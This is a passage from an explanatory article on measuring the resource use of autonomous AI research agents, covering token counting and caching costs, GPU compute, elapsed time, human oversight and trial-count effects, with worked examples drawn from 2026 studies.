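# Measuring the runtime, token use and human intervention of autonomous research agents

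## What a research agent does and what it uses up

An autonomous research agent is an AI system that does experimental research with little human direction. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. A person gives the agent a question and a way of testing answers, often a share of a computer cluster. The agent then proposes experiments, writes and runs the code, and interprets the results, working for hours or weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that by OpenAI's count agents finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks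 without human help, and that some researchers' use of agents costs $23,000 a day.

Such a bill covers only part of what a research agent uses. The work also takes processor time for the experiments, days or weeks of calendar time, and the attention of whoever supervises the agent. Published results often leave some of this out.

### One cycle of the loop

*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a very simple case, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model. The agent could edit only one file and had one number to improve, and every experiment had the same time limit. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then made the same 20 changes to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster.

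Each of those 700 rounds took several steps, and the language model performed only some of them. A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a training job itself. The software around it, which developers call the harness, does that. The harness builds the text that goes to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and determines when to stop. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists the harness's parts as the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails.

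*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The harness combines its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

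Providers count and bill model usage in tokens, the units of text that make up both the prompt and the reply. A token is a short word or part of a word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a 600-word page is about 800 tokens. Input tokens are the text given to the model, and output tokens are the text it generates. Output includes reasoning tokens, which the model generates before its answer. The customer pays for these but does not see them in the reply.

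A model's context is all the text it receives in one call. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, so, as Anthropic explains, the harness must resend all past actions and instructions each time. The context therefore grows as the work goes on, and each call uses more input tokens. Every model has a maximum context length, and Codex's harness replaces the history with a shorter version when the context passes a set threshold.

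For a research agent, much of that history is a record of experiments. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which applied an agent to aerospace control problems, gave the model the same material in the same order at every turn: any warnings, the research instructions, a summary of what random search had achieved, the experiments so far and the current settings. The model then had to either propose an experiment or stop the research and state a conclusion. Each proposal included a hypothesis, the settings to change and a numerical threshold for failure, written down beforehand. One module of the harness ran the experiments, and another kept the loop going and enforced its end.

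A trial is an experiment or candidate solution that the harness runs and scores. It usually takes several calls to the model, because the agent may read files, edit code, correct an error and read the score in separate calls. The number of trials is therefore a poor guide to the number of tokens. The calls form an inner loop and can follow each other within seconds, while the trials form an outer loop that moves only as fast as the experiments finish.

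### How a run ends

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the stop. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) defines a run in much the same way and adds two terms for how it ends. The stopping policy is the rule that halts the run, for instance when the score has stalled. The budget is a hard limit on what the run may use, measured in tokens, dollars, number of operations or wall-clock time, which is the elapsed time from start to finish, including waiting.

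Developers limit what research agents use in different units. Among the ten systems that Akhbari compared, AIRA₂, an agent for machine-learning tasks, has a budget in GPU-hours (one graphics processor, the chip that does most AI computing, used for one hour). MetaGPT, which writes software, has a budget in tokens and dollars. Glia, which writes scheduling code for computer clusters, may run 15 simulations and spend about $30. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of research ideas generated by language models, allowed at most 20 model calls for each proposal. These limits cannot be converted into one another, because the number of tokens in 20 calls can differ greatly with the length of the context, and a limit of 15 simulations does not set how long they run.

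A run's budget does not measure what the run used. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent with tools for materials research had 24 hours of wall-clock time for each run, and no run used it all. Each run ended once the agent had gone three rounds without calling a tool, so reporting 24 hours as the duration would overstate it. The agent in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) had no fixed limit. It was instructed to carry on until a person stopped it, and if it paused, an automatic message told it to continue, typically for 50 to 200 iterations. Its developers still published a figure of about 70 million generated tokens for all the final experiments combined.

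### The four resources and who sees them

The four resources that a run uses up are model usage, experiment compute, elapsed time and human attention. Model usage is the tokens that the model reads and produces. Experiment compute is the processor time of the experiments that the agent launches, excluding the computing needed to run the model itself. Human attention includes interventions, in which a person changes, permits or restores what the agent does, and time spent watching or checking without changing anything.

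Token use, processor time and elapsed time leave a record whether or not anyone plans to publish it. The model provider bills by the token, so it returns a count with each response and keeps the totals on a usage dashboard. On a shared cluster, the scheduler that queues jobs and assigns processors to them logs when each job starts and ends. Elapsed time needs only a clock. Human attention is not recorded automatically, and normally nobody sees the total, including the people who gave it. Even Akhbari's formal definition of the cost of a run, a sum over every tool call, message and structural change the agents make, has no term for their supervisor's time.

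The four can also increase independently. A job waiting in the queue adds to the runtime without using any GPUs. Once it starts training, it uses GPU-hours, but the agent's language model may be idle. A single figure for resource use can therefore miss most of what a run consumed.

### A ten-week run as a ledger

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one long run and covers all four resources. The two researchers, at University College Dublin, asked a single general-purpose language model to design an image classifier and let it choose the hypotheses, change the code and interpret the results. The classifier was a vision transformer, a type of network that normally compares different regions of a picture with each other. The researchers allowed this one to compare only channels, the separate sets of features that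 the network extracts, so the best-known methods did not apply.

In each cycle, the agent read its research log, proposed one change with written reasons, edited the code and checked the design against its size and compute limits. It then logged the plan, submitted one training job to the cluster and ended its turn. A small script watched for the job to finish and then prompted the agent again. The agent read and logged the accuracy. It kept the change if the new design beat the best so far and reversed it otherwise.

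Ending the turn saved tokens, since an agent that keeps checking with the scheduler whether a job has finished uses tokens on every check. The agent's own steps were short. A literature search took a few seconds, the edit took under a minute, and submitting the job and interpreting the result each took seconds. Training took from minutes to days, and the queue was often the longest part of the cycle.

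| Resource | What the run used | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | About 10 weeks, roughly 90% of it queueing or training | Rounded; queueing and training not separated |
| Experiment compute | About 2,400 GPU-hours over some 150 jobs | Rounded total |
| Model usage | Tens of millions of tokens | Estimate from the budget; no systematic log |
| Human interventions | Nine entries | Itemised by phase, with at least two repairs missing |
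| Passive oversight | One to two hours a day in active phases | Rough range |

The entries can be partly checked against each other. The agent ran one job at a time on at most two GPUs, so if no jobs overlapped, 2,400 GPU-hours means at least 1,200 hours of training, or fifty of the seventy days. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute 10% of the elapsed time, or a week, to agent activity, which leaves at most two weeks for queueing. The week of agent activity is harder to account for, because the agent's steps in one cycle add up to perhaps two minutes, or about five hours over 150 jobs. Re-reading a long research log and stalls at the provider's token rate limit may each explain some of the difference, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

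The token count is the least precise measure of the machine's resource use, although it should have been among the easiest to obtain. "Tens of millions" could mean 20 million or 90 million. Token use mattered in this run because the rate limit interrupted long sessions until the researchers reduced how much the agent had to re-read at each turn.

The nine entries for human input begin with the research brief and end with the decision to stop. In between, the researchers told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job, gave it access to the literature, moved it to harder datasets and larger models, and pushed it towards bolder ideas when progress had stalled. The researchers present this list as complete, but their appendix describes two further repairs, a script that blocked training on the cluster's login machine and another that simplified the scheduler's replies after the agent had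 mistaken queued jobs for running ones. The appendix also gives inconsistent counts of how often the agent broke the login rule, once in one passage and twice in another.

Daily oversight probably took more human time than the interventions. At one to two hours a day, it would total 70 to 140 hours if all seventy days were active, or roughly two to three and a half working weeks. The true total is likely lower, because the range applies only to active phases. Still, a reader who saw only the list of nine interventions would think the run needed a person about once a week.

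The paper's main results table is a normal one, and it contains none of the five entries in the ledger. Its columns give the phase, the dataset, the design's name and size, and its accuracy after shorter and longer training. It shows that accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, rose from 69.67% to 95.10% in the first phase, and that accuracy on the much larger ImageNet rose from 77.65% to 77.91% in the last. Safdar and Saadeldin report the five entries elsewhere, mostly in an appendix, but a comparison with other systems that copied only the accuracy figures would omit them.

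The agent's first change brought 21.41 of the 26.92 percentage points that it eventually gained on CIFAR-10, or about 80% of the total. ImageNet jobs took most of the GPU-hours, but the eighteen hypotheses that the agent tried there gained only 0.26 points combined. The results table has one empty cell, where the final design's accuracy after full training should be, because the researchers decided against using another week of high-end GPU time to confirm so small a gain.

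They don't claim that the agent was cheaper than a human researcher. The ledger couldn't support that claim because it has no prices and no human worked on the same problem with the same compute.

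## Counting tokens and pricing them

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent used tens of millions of tokens, although in each cycle it wrote little more than a plan, a small code change and a note on the result. The total is high mainly because the harness re-sends the history at every call.

### How re-reading adds up

A round here means one call to the model and the tool call that follows it. Suppose that the context starts at c tokens and that every round adds a tokens, which include the model's reply and the tool's output. The first round then has c input tokens, the second has c + a, the third has c + 2a, and round n has c + (n − 1)a. The total over n rounds is:

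total input = nc + a·n(n − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the second grows roughly with its square. With a starting context of 10,000 tokens, 2,000 more in each round and 50 rounds, the first term is 500,000 and the second is 2.45 million, for a total of 2.95 million input tokens. The last prompt contains everything the model has received during the run but is only 108,000 tokens long, so the model processes each of those tokens about 27 times on average. Doubling the run to 100 rounds would raise the total to 10.9 million input tokens, 3.7 times as many.

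The formula assumes that the harness never shortens the history. Many harnesses do, but contexts still grow a lot in practice. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model re-read an average of 70,000 tokens per call in the first tenth of a session and 372,000 in the last tenth, while the length of its replies hardly changed. Over the ten weeks, it re-read 260 tokens for every token it generated.

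### From tokens to dollars

Providers reduce the cost of re-reading by caching. When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its earlier processing and charge less for that part. Some providers, including Anthropic, also charge extra for storing new text in the cache. The bill for a run is then:

cost = U·p(input) + W·p(write) + R·p(read) + O·p(output) + F

U is uncached input, W is new input that the provider processes and stores (cache writes), R is input it takes from the cache (cache reads), and O is output. Each p is a price per token. F covers fees that don't depend on tokens, such as charges for tools or hosting. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists a fee of $0.08 for each hour an agent session runs on its hosted service, or about $13 for a week of continuous running.

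Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, checked the four token terms against real bills for 2,848 runs of Claude Code. The typical error was about 1% per run. However, the formula left 8.7% of total spending unexplained, so its error must have been much larger in some runs.

The table below prices the 50-round case, assuming that 400 of the 2,000 tokens added in each round are output. The illustrative prices per million tokens are $5 for uncached input, $6.25 for cache writes, $0.50 for cache reads and $25 for output. They match Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 5 at the end of August 2026.

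| | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, first reading | 108,000 | $0.54 | $0.68 |
| Input, re-reading | 2,842,000 | $14.21 | $1.42 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | 2,970,000 | $15.25 | $2.60 |

Caching cuts the bill to about a sixth, but re-reading is still the largest item and grows with the square of the number of rounds. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), which used agents to turn a textbook into machine-checkable mathematics, makes a similar calculation. Its logs contained only total input and output, so the researchers used the growth formula to estimate what caching had saved. At the prices they assumed, caching slightly raises the cost of a five-round run and starts to save money at six rounds.

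The saving also depends on timing, which matters because research agents often wait for experiments. Anthropic keeps text in the cache for five minutes by default, or for an hour if the customer pays twice the input price to store it. If a training job outlasts the cache, the provider must process the whole history again. Suppose the 50-round run includes four such waits, before rounds 11, 21, 31 and 41. The provider must then store 232,000 tokens again instead of reading them from the cache. This adds $1.33 and brings the total to $3.93, about 50% more than without the waits.

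The price of cache reads can matter more than the prices people usually compare. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same list prices for uncached input, cache writes and output, but cache reads cost $1.00 per million tokens on Fable 5 and $0.25 on Fable 5.1. The input for the 50-round run would cost $4.19 on Fable 5 and $2.06 on Fable 5.1.

### How logs miscount tokens

Providers count input tokens differently. Anthropic's usage records exclude cached tokens from the input count and list cache writes and cache reads in separate fields, so the total input is the sum of all three. Other providers include cached tokens in the prompt count and also report how many tokens came from the cache. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses the second kind of record, so its cost formula subtracts the cached tokens from the prompt count before applying the full input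 price.

Anyone who confuses the two conventions may count cached tokens twice. In the last round of the 50-round run, the model reads 108,000 tokens, of which 106,000 come from the cache. A log that follows Anthropic's convention records 2,000 new tokens and 106,000 cache reads, which add up to the correct total. Under the other convention, the log records 108,000 prompt tokens and 106,000 cached tokens, but the first figure already includes the second, so adding them gives 214,000. Over the whole run, this mistake would raise the input count from 2.95 million tokens to 5.79 million.

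Treating Anthropic's input count as the total can miss nearly all of the tokens. In the trace that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, that field held 0.017% of the 993 million tokens, and input and output together held 0.38%. Reasoning tokens are easy to count twice, because providers usually include them in the output count and also list them separately. *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (2026) warns against adding such components to the totals again.

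Even with the right convention, the log may contain duplicates or gaps. Claude Code writes a separate record for each part of a reply and attaches the full reply's usage to every one. The log of a resumed session also begins with a copy of the earlier session's log. Vartziotis and colleagues removed these duplicates before counting. They also found that the main session's log included only the last call of each subagent, an additional instance of the agent that handles delegated work in its own context. As a result, the log showed 6.0 million tokens for 106 delegated tasks that had used 59.8 million.

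*NatureBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can match results published in Nature-family journals, and it reports each agent's average input tokens, output tokens and cost. Its input figure adds uncached input, cache writes and cache reads. When the researchers ran non-Anthropic models through Claude Code, the logs of output tokens were incomplete, so they estimated the output from the text that the agent had written, at four characters per token. This estimate would miss any reasoning that the log does not show.

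### Fewer tokens at a higher price

Some researchers deliberately leave out cached tokens. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026), a study of how agents manage their context, counts only uncached input and output in its main results. This choice can decide which system looks more efficient. The context-compression method tested in *Stable Geometry* reduced total usage from 2.69 million to 2.11 million tokens per task. Cached input fell from 2.60 million to 1.82 million, but uncached input rose from 48,700 to 201,480 because changing the history makes part of the cache unusable. At the illustrative prices, the combined cost of uncached input, cached input and ordinary output would rise from $1.85 to $2.31.

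Weinberger and Hozez, of the company PointFive, saw the same effect on actual bills when they tested tools that shorten command output before it reaches the model. The most aggressive tool removed 38.4% of the tool-output tokens, yet the bill rose by 6.8%. Tool output accounted for only about 3% of the cost, so there was little to save. The shortened text also sometimes led the agent to search again or run more tests, and every extra round re-sent the whole context.

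Their runs were short, averaging about 4.5 model replies, so the standing instructions and tool descriptions in the starting context made up about 75% of the cost. In the 50-round case, the starting context accounts for only 17% of the input tokens. A research agent with a long history of experiments may therefore gain more from compression than these coding agents did.

### How coding agents spend tokens

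*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the token use of eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check the repair. Each model attempted each problem four times, for a total of 16,000 runs, all using the OpenHands harness. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

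These are coding tasks, in which the agent has a known fault to repair and doesn't have to wait days for a training job or decide whether a small gain is real. Research agents also re-send their history, so the same mechanism affects them, but the figures below may not carry over to research.

An average run used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-step question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a chat about a coding problem. Input tokens accounted for most of the difference. In a closer analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads used the most tokens and cost the most at every stage, even though an output token costs 50 times as much as a token read from the cache at that model's list prices.

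The token counts are more reliable than the dollar figures. For the Claude models, Bai and colleagues calculate uncached input by subtracting cache reads from total input, then add a charge for cache writes. *When History Is Multimodal* subtracts both cache reads and cache writes. If the total includes cache writes, Bai and colleagues' formula charges for new text twice. This could explain why their uncached input and cache writes were nearly equal, while in the trace from Vartziotis and colleagues cache writes were almost 290 times as large as uncached input. Bai and colleagues' formula for GPT-5 also charges cached input at a fifth of the normal price, although the price they quote is a tenth.

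**Variation between runs.** According to the paper's abstract, one run can use as much as 30 times the tokens of another on the same task. Its figures also show that the most expensive run costs about twice as much as the cheapest. The second figure is the ratio between the most expensive and the cheapest of four runs for each model and problem, averaged over the 500 problems, whereas the 30-fold difference is the most extreme case. Someone planning a budget should expect the cost of repeated runs to differ by a factor of about two, and should set a hard limit in case a rare run costs far more.

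The researchers ranked the four runs on each problem by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agent more often opened and edited the same files again. Comparing runs on the same problem is more informative than comparing across problems, because runs on harder problems both cost more and fail more often.

All eight models solved 230 of the problems and failed on another 100. They generally used more tokens on the 100 they all failed. The increase was less than half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models keep trying because they have no reliable way to recognise a problem they can't solve. An average that leaves out failed runs would usually understate the cost. *Rollout Cards* (2026), an audit of 50 research repositories,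 found some software that silently drops incomplete runs.

On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. The models ranked similarly on the problems that all of them solved and those that all of them failed, so the gap doesn't come from some models attempting harder problems. The study used only one harness, so it can't show how much the harness matters. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which examined why agents fail, tested combinations of model and harness. Average input ranged from 112,000 tokens per run for Claude Sonnet 5 in one harness to 3.49 million for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another, a 31-fold difference. Among the 13 combinations that shared a harness, it was about tenfold.

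### Predicting the bill

Human estimates of difficulty are a weak guide to token use. Experts had estimated how long each SWE-bench problem would take a professional developer. Bai and colleagues compared the ranking of problems by estimated time with the ranking by tokens used and found a Kendall's tau of 0.32, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

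The agents' own predictions were not much better. Before attempting a problem, each agent could inspect the code and run tests, and then had to estimate how many tokens the repair would take. Predicted and actual use had a correlation of at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate, especially for input tokens. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as the task, but those of two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the task.

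A test run gives a better prediction. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran a single model, Kimi K3, on five problems from SWE-bench Verified. Smékal wrote twelve versions of each task description and ran each version 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, 2,700 runs in total. The fullest version had eight sections, including examples of the correct behaviour and a list of requirements. One of the shortest had only a header and a "user story", a brief account of what the user needs.

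Cutting the full description down to the user story raised the cost by an average of 29.7%. The increase ranged from 13% on one problem to 115% on another, so the average is uncertain (90% credible interval 5% to 59%). Removing a single section usually made little difference, but removing the examples of correct behaviour increased the number of rounds by 7%. None of the cuts had a clear effect on the success rate. Reasoning effort affected cost much more than the description did. The average run cost $0.12 at the lowest setting and $0.56 at the highest.

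The description did not affect how much repeated runs varied. With the same description and effort, the typical spread was a factor of 1.34 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). If costs follow a log-normal distribution, the most expensive of four runs would cost a little under twice as much as the cheapest. This is close to the average that Bai and colleagues reported, even though the model and harness were different. A 30-fold difference is far outside this spread, so it probably involves a run that stopped early or went badly wrong.

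To predict the cost of a new problem, Smékal first used the other four to learn how much each combination of description and effort costs relative to the rest. One run on the new problem, with the full description and low effort, then set the overall level. This test run cost $0.11 and reduced the median error from 161% to 36%. Ten test runs reduced it to 25%. With one test run, the correlation between predicted and actual cost was 0.72, and a buyer would have to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to cover the actual cost in 90% of cases.

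The method works because the agent can finish the whole task for eleven cents. Nobody can run a ten-week research project once just to find out what it will cost. A research team could try a shorter version with small experiments, but Smékal's data don't show how well that would predict the cost of the full run.

Smékal's results also differ from those of Bai and colleagues on what makes up the bill. In Smékal's data, output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, so cached input was not the main expense. In the trace from Vartziotis and colleagues, output was 0.4% of the tokens and would be about 10% of the cost at the illustrative prices. The split depends on the provider's prices, how often input is read from the cache and how much the model reasons, so a team has to calculate it for its own agent.

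### Dollars, tokens and joules

Dollar cost measures what the customer pays, but it changes when prices change. *Think or Remember* (2026) used 103 matched pairs of runs to compare agents that keep their earlier reasoning in the context with agents that drop it. It calculated the cost of the same runs under different caching arrangements. Dropping the reasoning cost more when the provider could reuse its processing of text the model had generated, and less when it could reuse nothing.

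A lower list price doesn't guarantee a lower bill, because a cheaper model may use more tokens. According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of reasoning models by Chen and colleagues found that the model with the lower list price actually cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons. Token counts don't change when prices do, but they treat cached and generated tokens as equal, and different models divide text into tokens differently.

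Energy, measured in joules, is a physical measure of resource use that doesn't depend on prices. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for research, describes tokens and dollars as noisy substitutes for it. One of the survey's examples is *SWEnergy* (Tripathy, Harshit and Vaidhyanathan, 2025), which measured the energy use of four coding harnesses on one workstation. The researchers ran each harness with two small models on 50 software problems, three times each. Sensors recorded the energy used by the CPU and graphics processor, and the researchers subtracted what the machine uses when idle.

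The table shows the average run with one of the models, Gemma-3 4B. The dollar column is an estimate of what the same tokens would cost through a paid service.

| Harness | Energy (kJ) | Tokens | Estimated price | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover | 216 | 405,000 | $0.008 | 27.1 |
| SWE-Agent | 35 | 789,000 | $0.031 | 5.6 |
| Mini SWE Agent | 23 | 548,000 | $0.022 | 3.2 |
| OpenHands | 23 | 106,000 | $0.004 | 4.1 |

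AutoCodeRover used 9.4 times as much energy as OpenHands, the harness that used the least. It also used six times as much energy as SWE-Agent, although SWE-Agent used almost twice as many tokens and would have cost nearly four times as much. AutoCodeRover's runs were far longer, and the CPU used half of its energy. The CPU also runs the harness and its tools, and neither token counts nor token prices include that work.

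None of the four harnesses solved any problems with this model. With the other model, AutoCodeRover solved an average of two out of 50, and the other three solved none. The experiment therefore mostly measures the energy used in failed attempts. Tripathy and colleagues attribute much of this energy to loops in which the model repeated the same mistake and the harness did not stop it. Stronger models might get stuck less often, which could change the ranking.

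Tripathy and colleagues could measure energy because they ran the models on their own machine. Customers of a commercial provider have only token counts, from which they must estimate energy use. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated the energy used in their ten-week trace in two ways. EcoLogits, an existing tool that bases its estimate on output and ignores input, gave about 10 kWh. Their own model, which includes cached input, gave about 250 kWh. They had no measurements for such long contexts to check either figure against, and they place their own towards the high end of the plausible range. Whether energy is measured or modelled can therefore affect the reported figure more than which of two agents used it.

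## Experiment compute and the number of trials

A research agent also launches training jobs, simulations or laboratory measurements. The research team pays for all of them, including those that crash or make the result worse, and together they can cost far more than running the agent's own model.

### When the experiments cost more than the model

SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on clusters and cloud servers, gave Claude Code 16 GPUs and Karpathy's task of improving the training of a small language model. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 five-minute experiments and got valid results from about 700. SkyPilot puts the cost at about $9 for the model and about $260 for GPU time. The first 200 or so experiments produced about three-quarters of the improvement, and the last 210 produced almost none.

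*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that studied copper–zinc catalysts for several weeks and used about 970 GPU-hours on 191 quantum-mechanical simulations. The simulations would cost $1,900 to $2,900 at $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, the cloud price that *AlphaLab* (2026) quotes for Nvidia's H100. Fei and colleagues kept no central token log, so they estimate the model's cost from the prices of single calls, at no more than a few tens of dollars.

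That estimate is probably too low. The most expensive call cost $0.006, which is the price of re-reading only 12,000 cached tokens at the illustrative prices used earlier. If each of the agent's 13,679 tool calls followed a model call with 100,000 tokens of cached history, re-reading alone would cost about $680. The simulations would still be the larger expense, but by a factor of about three or four instead of a hundred.

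In other projects, token and GPU costs are closer to each other. *AlphaLab*, which describes a multi-agent system for optimisation research, reports $120 to $200 in tokens for a typical campaign of 50 experiments and estimates $100 to $600 for GPUs. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, estimates the two costs at $300 and $360 for one full pass. *AlphaLab*'s agents used $3 to $4 of tokens per experiment, and more towards the end, when the history was longer. SkyPilot's agent used about one cent per experiment, probably because it launched 10 to 13 small variants at a time.

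It can also be unclear whether model calls are a cost of the agent or of the experiments. *Glite ARF* (2026) lists $449.69 of model calls and $48.62 of rented GPU time for one campaign. The experiments made those model calls, for instance to rate texts against a rubric, so they belong with the cost of the trials rather than the agent. The coding agents that ran the research had flat-rate subscriptions, and the total leaves out their tokens.

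An expensive agent can leave less money for experiments. *LLMZero* (2026) compared a fixed workflow for tuning the training of language models with an agent that made its own decisions in one long conversation. The agent's model bill was 73 times the workflow's, so the researchers limited the agent to less than 700 GPU-hours.

Even GPU-hour totals need checking. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) found in a preliminary phase that the scheduler's figures alone captured less than half of the compute, so it used the records of completed jobs instead. If such records leave out jobs that crashed, the total will still be too low.

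### The trials behind the best result

A research agent normally keeps its best candidate and discards the others, and its developers report the best score. Red Hat (2026) ran Karpathy's setup on its own platform and reduced the model's prediction error by 2.3%. It also reports that the agent ran 198 experiments and kept 29 of the changes. Readers need both numbers to work out that 169 of the experiments were unsuccessful.

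Discarded trials can be useful. Only 58 of the 191 simulations in *MatHarness* supply the reported results, but the other 133 include tests that established how precise the calculations had to be. Duplicates are harder to justify. When *AutoScientists* (2026) stopped six agents from sharing records, five of them separately found the same first improvement. The paper estimates that duplicates took about a third of the 50-experiment budget.

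The number of trials matters for comparisons because more attempts raise the best score even if the agent is no better. If each trial independently has probability p of reaching a target, the chance that at least one of N trials reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 5%, that chance is 64% with 20 trials and 99.4% with 100. Akhbari warns that a gain that seems to come from a better design may instead come from this kind of extra search.

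Picking the best of several measurements has a similar effect. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) used agents to improve book recommendations at Amazon. They tested their best model on 11 dates. Its six suggestions included the customer's next purchase 6.90% of the time on the best date and 6.18% on average. These rates are 1.82 and 1.63 times that of the earlier hand-tuned model.

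The same problem arises when researchers choose between harnesses. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei et al., 2026) tested 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of a model and a mathematical problem, using more than 3.1 million trials. It compared five runs of each harness with a pool of 30 or 100 runs of a simple baseline, which always edits the best candidate so far. The top harness appeared to beat the baseline, with a p-value of 0.023. But in 30 independent comparisons of equally good harnesses, at least one p-value would be that low about half the time. Correcting for the number of harnesses raised the p-value to 0.678, which is no evidence of a difference.

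### Measuring how quickly a search improves

The number of trials gives the size of a search but not how soon it paid off. Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, propose a measure that includes both. Let N be the number of trials in the budget and rᵢ the score of trial i. The best result after n trials is:

R(n) = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

R(n) can rise or stay level but never falls, because the system keeps its best candidate. Its value at the end of the budget, R(N), is the final result that most papers report. Yang and Cao add the average of R(n) over the whole budget:

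mean of R(n) = (R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)) / N

The AUC reward is the mean of R(n), the search's result after n trials, over a budget of N trials. The name refers to the area under the curve of R(n), which is divided by N to give the mean. This is the result a team could expect if the search had to stop at a randomly chosen trial. Dividing the AUC reward by the final result, R(N), gives the convergence ratio, which measures how quickly the search approached that result.

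Suppose two systems run ten trials each, and both finish with a score of 0.8. Both score 0 until they reach 0.8, which system A does at trial 2 and system B at trial 9.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| R(1) | 0 | 0 |
| R(2) to R(8) | 0.8 | 0 |
| R(9) and R(10) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Mean of R(n) | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Convergence ratio | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The final results are equal, but A's mean is 4.5 times as high. The ratio is only useful alongside the final result, since a system that scores 0.1 on its first trial and never improves has a perfect ratio of 1. The mean can also favour speed over quality. A system that reached 1.0 at trial 9 would have found a better solution than A, but its mean would be only 0.20, far below A's.

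The mean also depends on the number of trials in the budget. If both systems ran for 100 trials without improving on 0.8, their means would be 0.79 and 0.74, and the large difference would almost disappear. Published means are therefore comparable only if N is the same.

A reader also can't always tell how an agent would perform with a smaller budget by cutting off the curve from a longer run. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) tested a laboratory agent on archived measurements of a plate of samples. With a budget of 28 measurements, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the samples in order and found the best one on the 21st measurement. With smaller budgets, it chose samples more selectively and usually found the best one around the seventh measurement. The researchers ran the 28-measurement case only once, but the result suggests that the first ten trials of a long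 search can look worse than a search planned for ten trials.

R(n) also ignores failed trials, which is reasonable only if the team needs a single good solution. One task in *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) requires 21 successful biosensor designs from 30 orders. In successful runs, an average of 70% of first-round designs were hits. Unsuccessful runs reached that rate only in the last round, when too few orders remained to reach 21.

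### Four search methods on twelve tasks

Yang and Cao compared four search methods on twelve tasks in which the agent has to make a program run faster. A candidate program scores 0 if it is no faster than a simple baseline and 0.5 if it matches a reference solution. The same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, wrote each candidate in a single reply without tools, so only the search method differed.

Greedy hill climbing improves many candidates separately and keeps every change that helps. Beam search keeps only the current best candidates and makes several variants of them. Tree search can return to promising earlier versions, and evolutionary search maintains a varied population from which it picks candidates to modify. Each method ran three times per task, with different random seeds and 500 trials per run, for a total of 72,000 trials.

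No search method was the most efficient on every task. Beam search improved fastest on several, including an image-blurring task. Evolutionary search did best where changes often crashed the program, probably because it could fall back on other candidates. On an encryption task, greedy search had the best final result but beam search had the higher mean.

Across all tasks and methods, the final result and the convergence ratio had a correlation of 0.40, so the final result is a weak guide to how quickly a search reached it. However, this correlation mixes differences between methods with differences between tasks, some of which were easy for every method.

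Part of beam search's early lead comes from the setup. Each method could keep up to 64 candidates at once. Greedy search divided its 500 trials among 64 chains, so each chain averaged fewer than eight changes. Beam search started from one program and fitted four generations of changes into its first 120 trials. With fewer chains, greedy search might have improved faster early on.

Yang and Cao then built an adaptive method, called fluid search, which decides during the run where to use the next trial. It maintains up to 64 hill-climbing chains and gives the next trial to the available chain with the highest priority:

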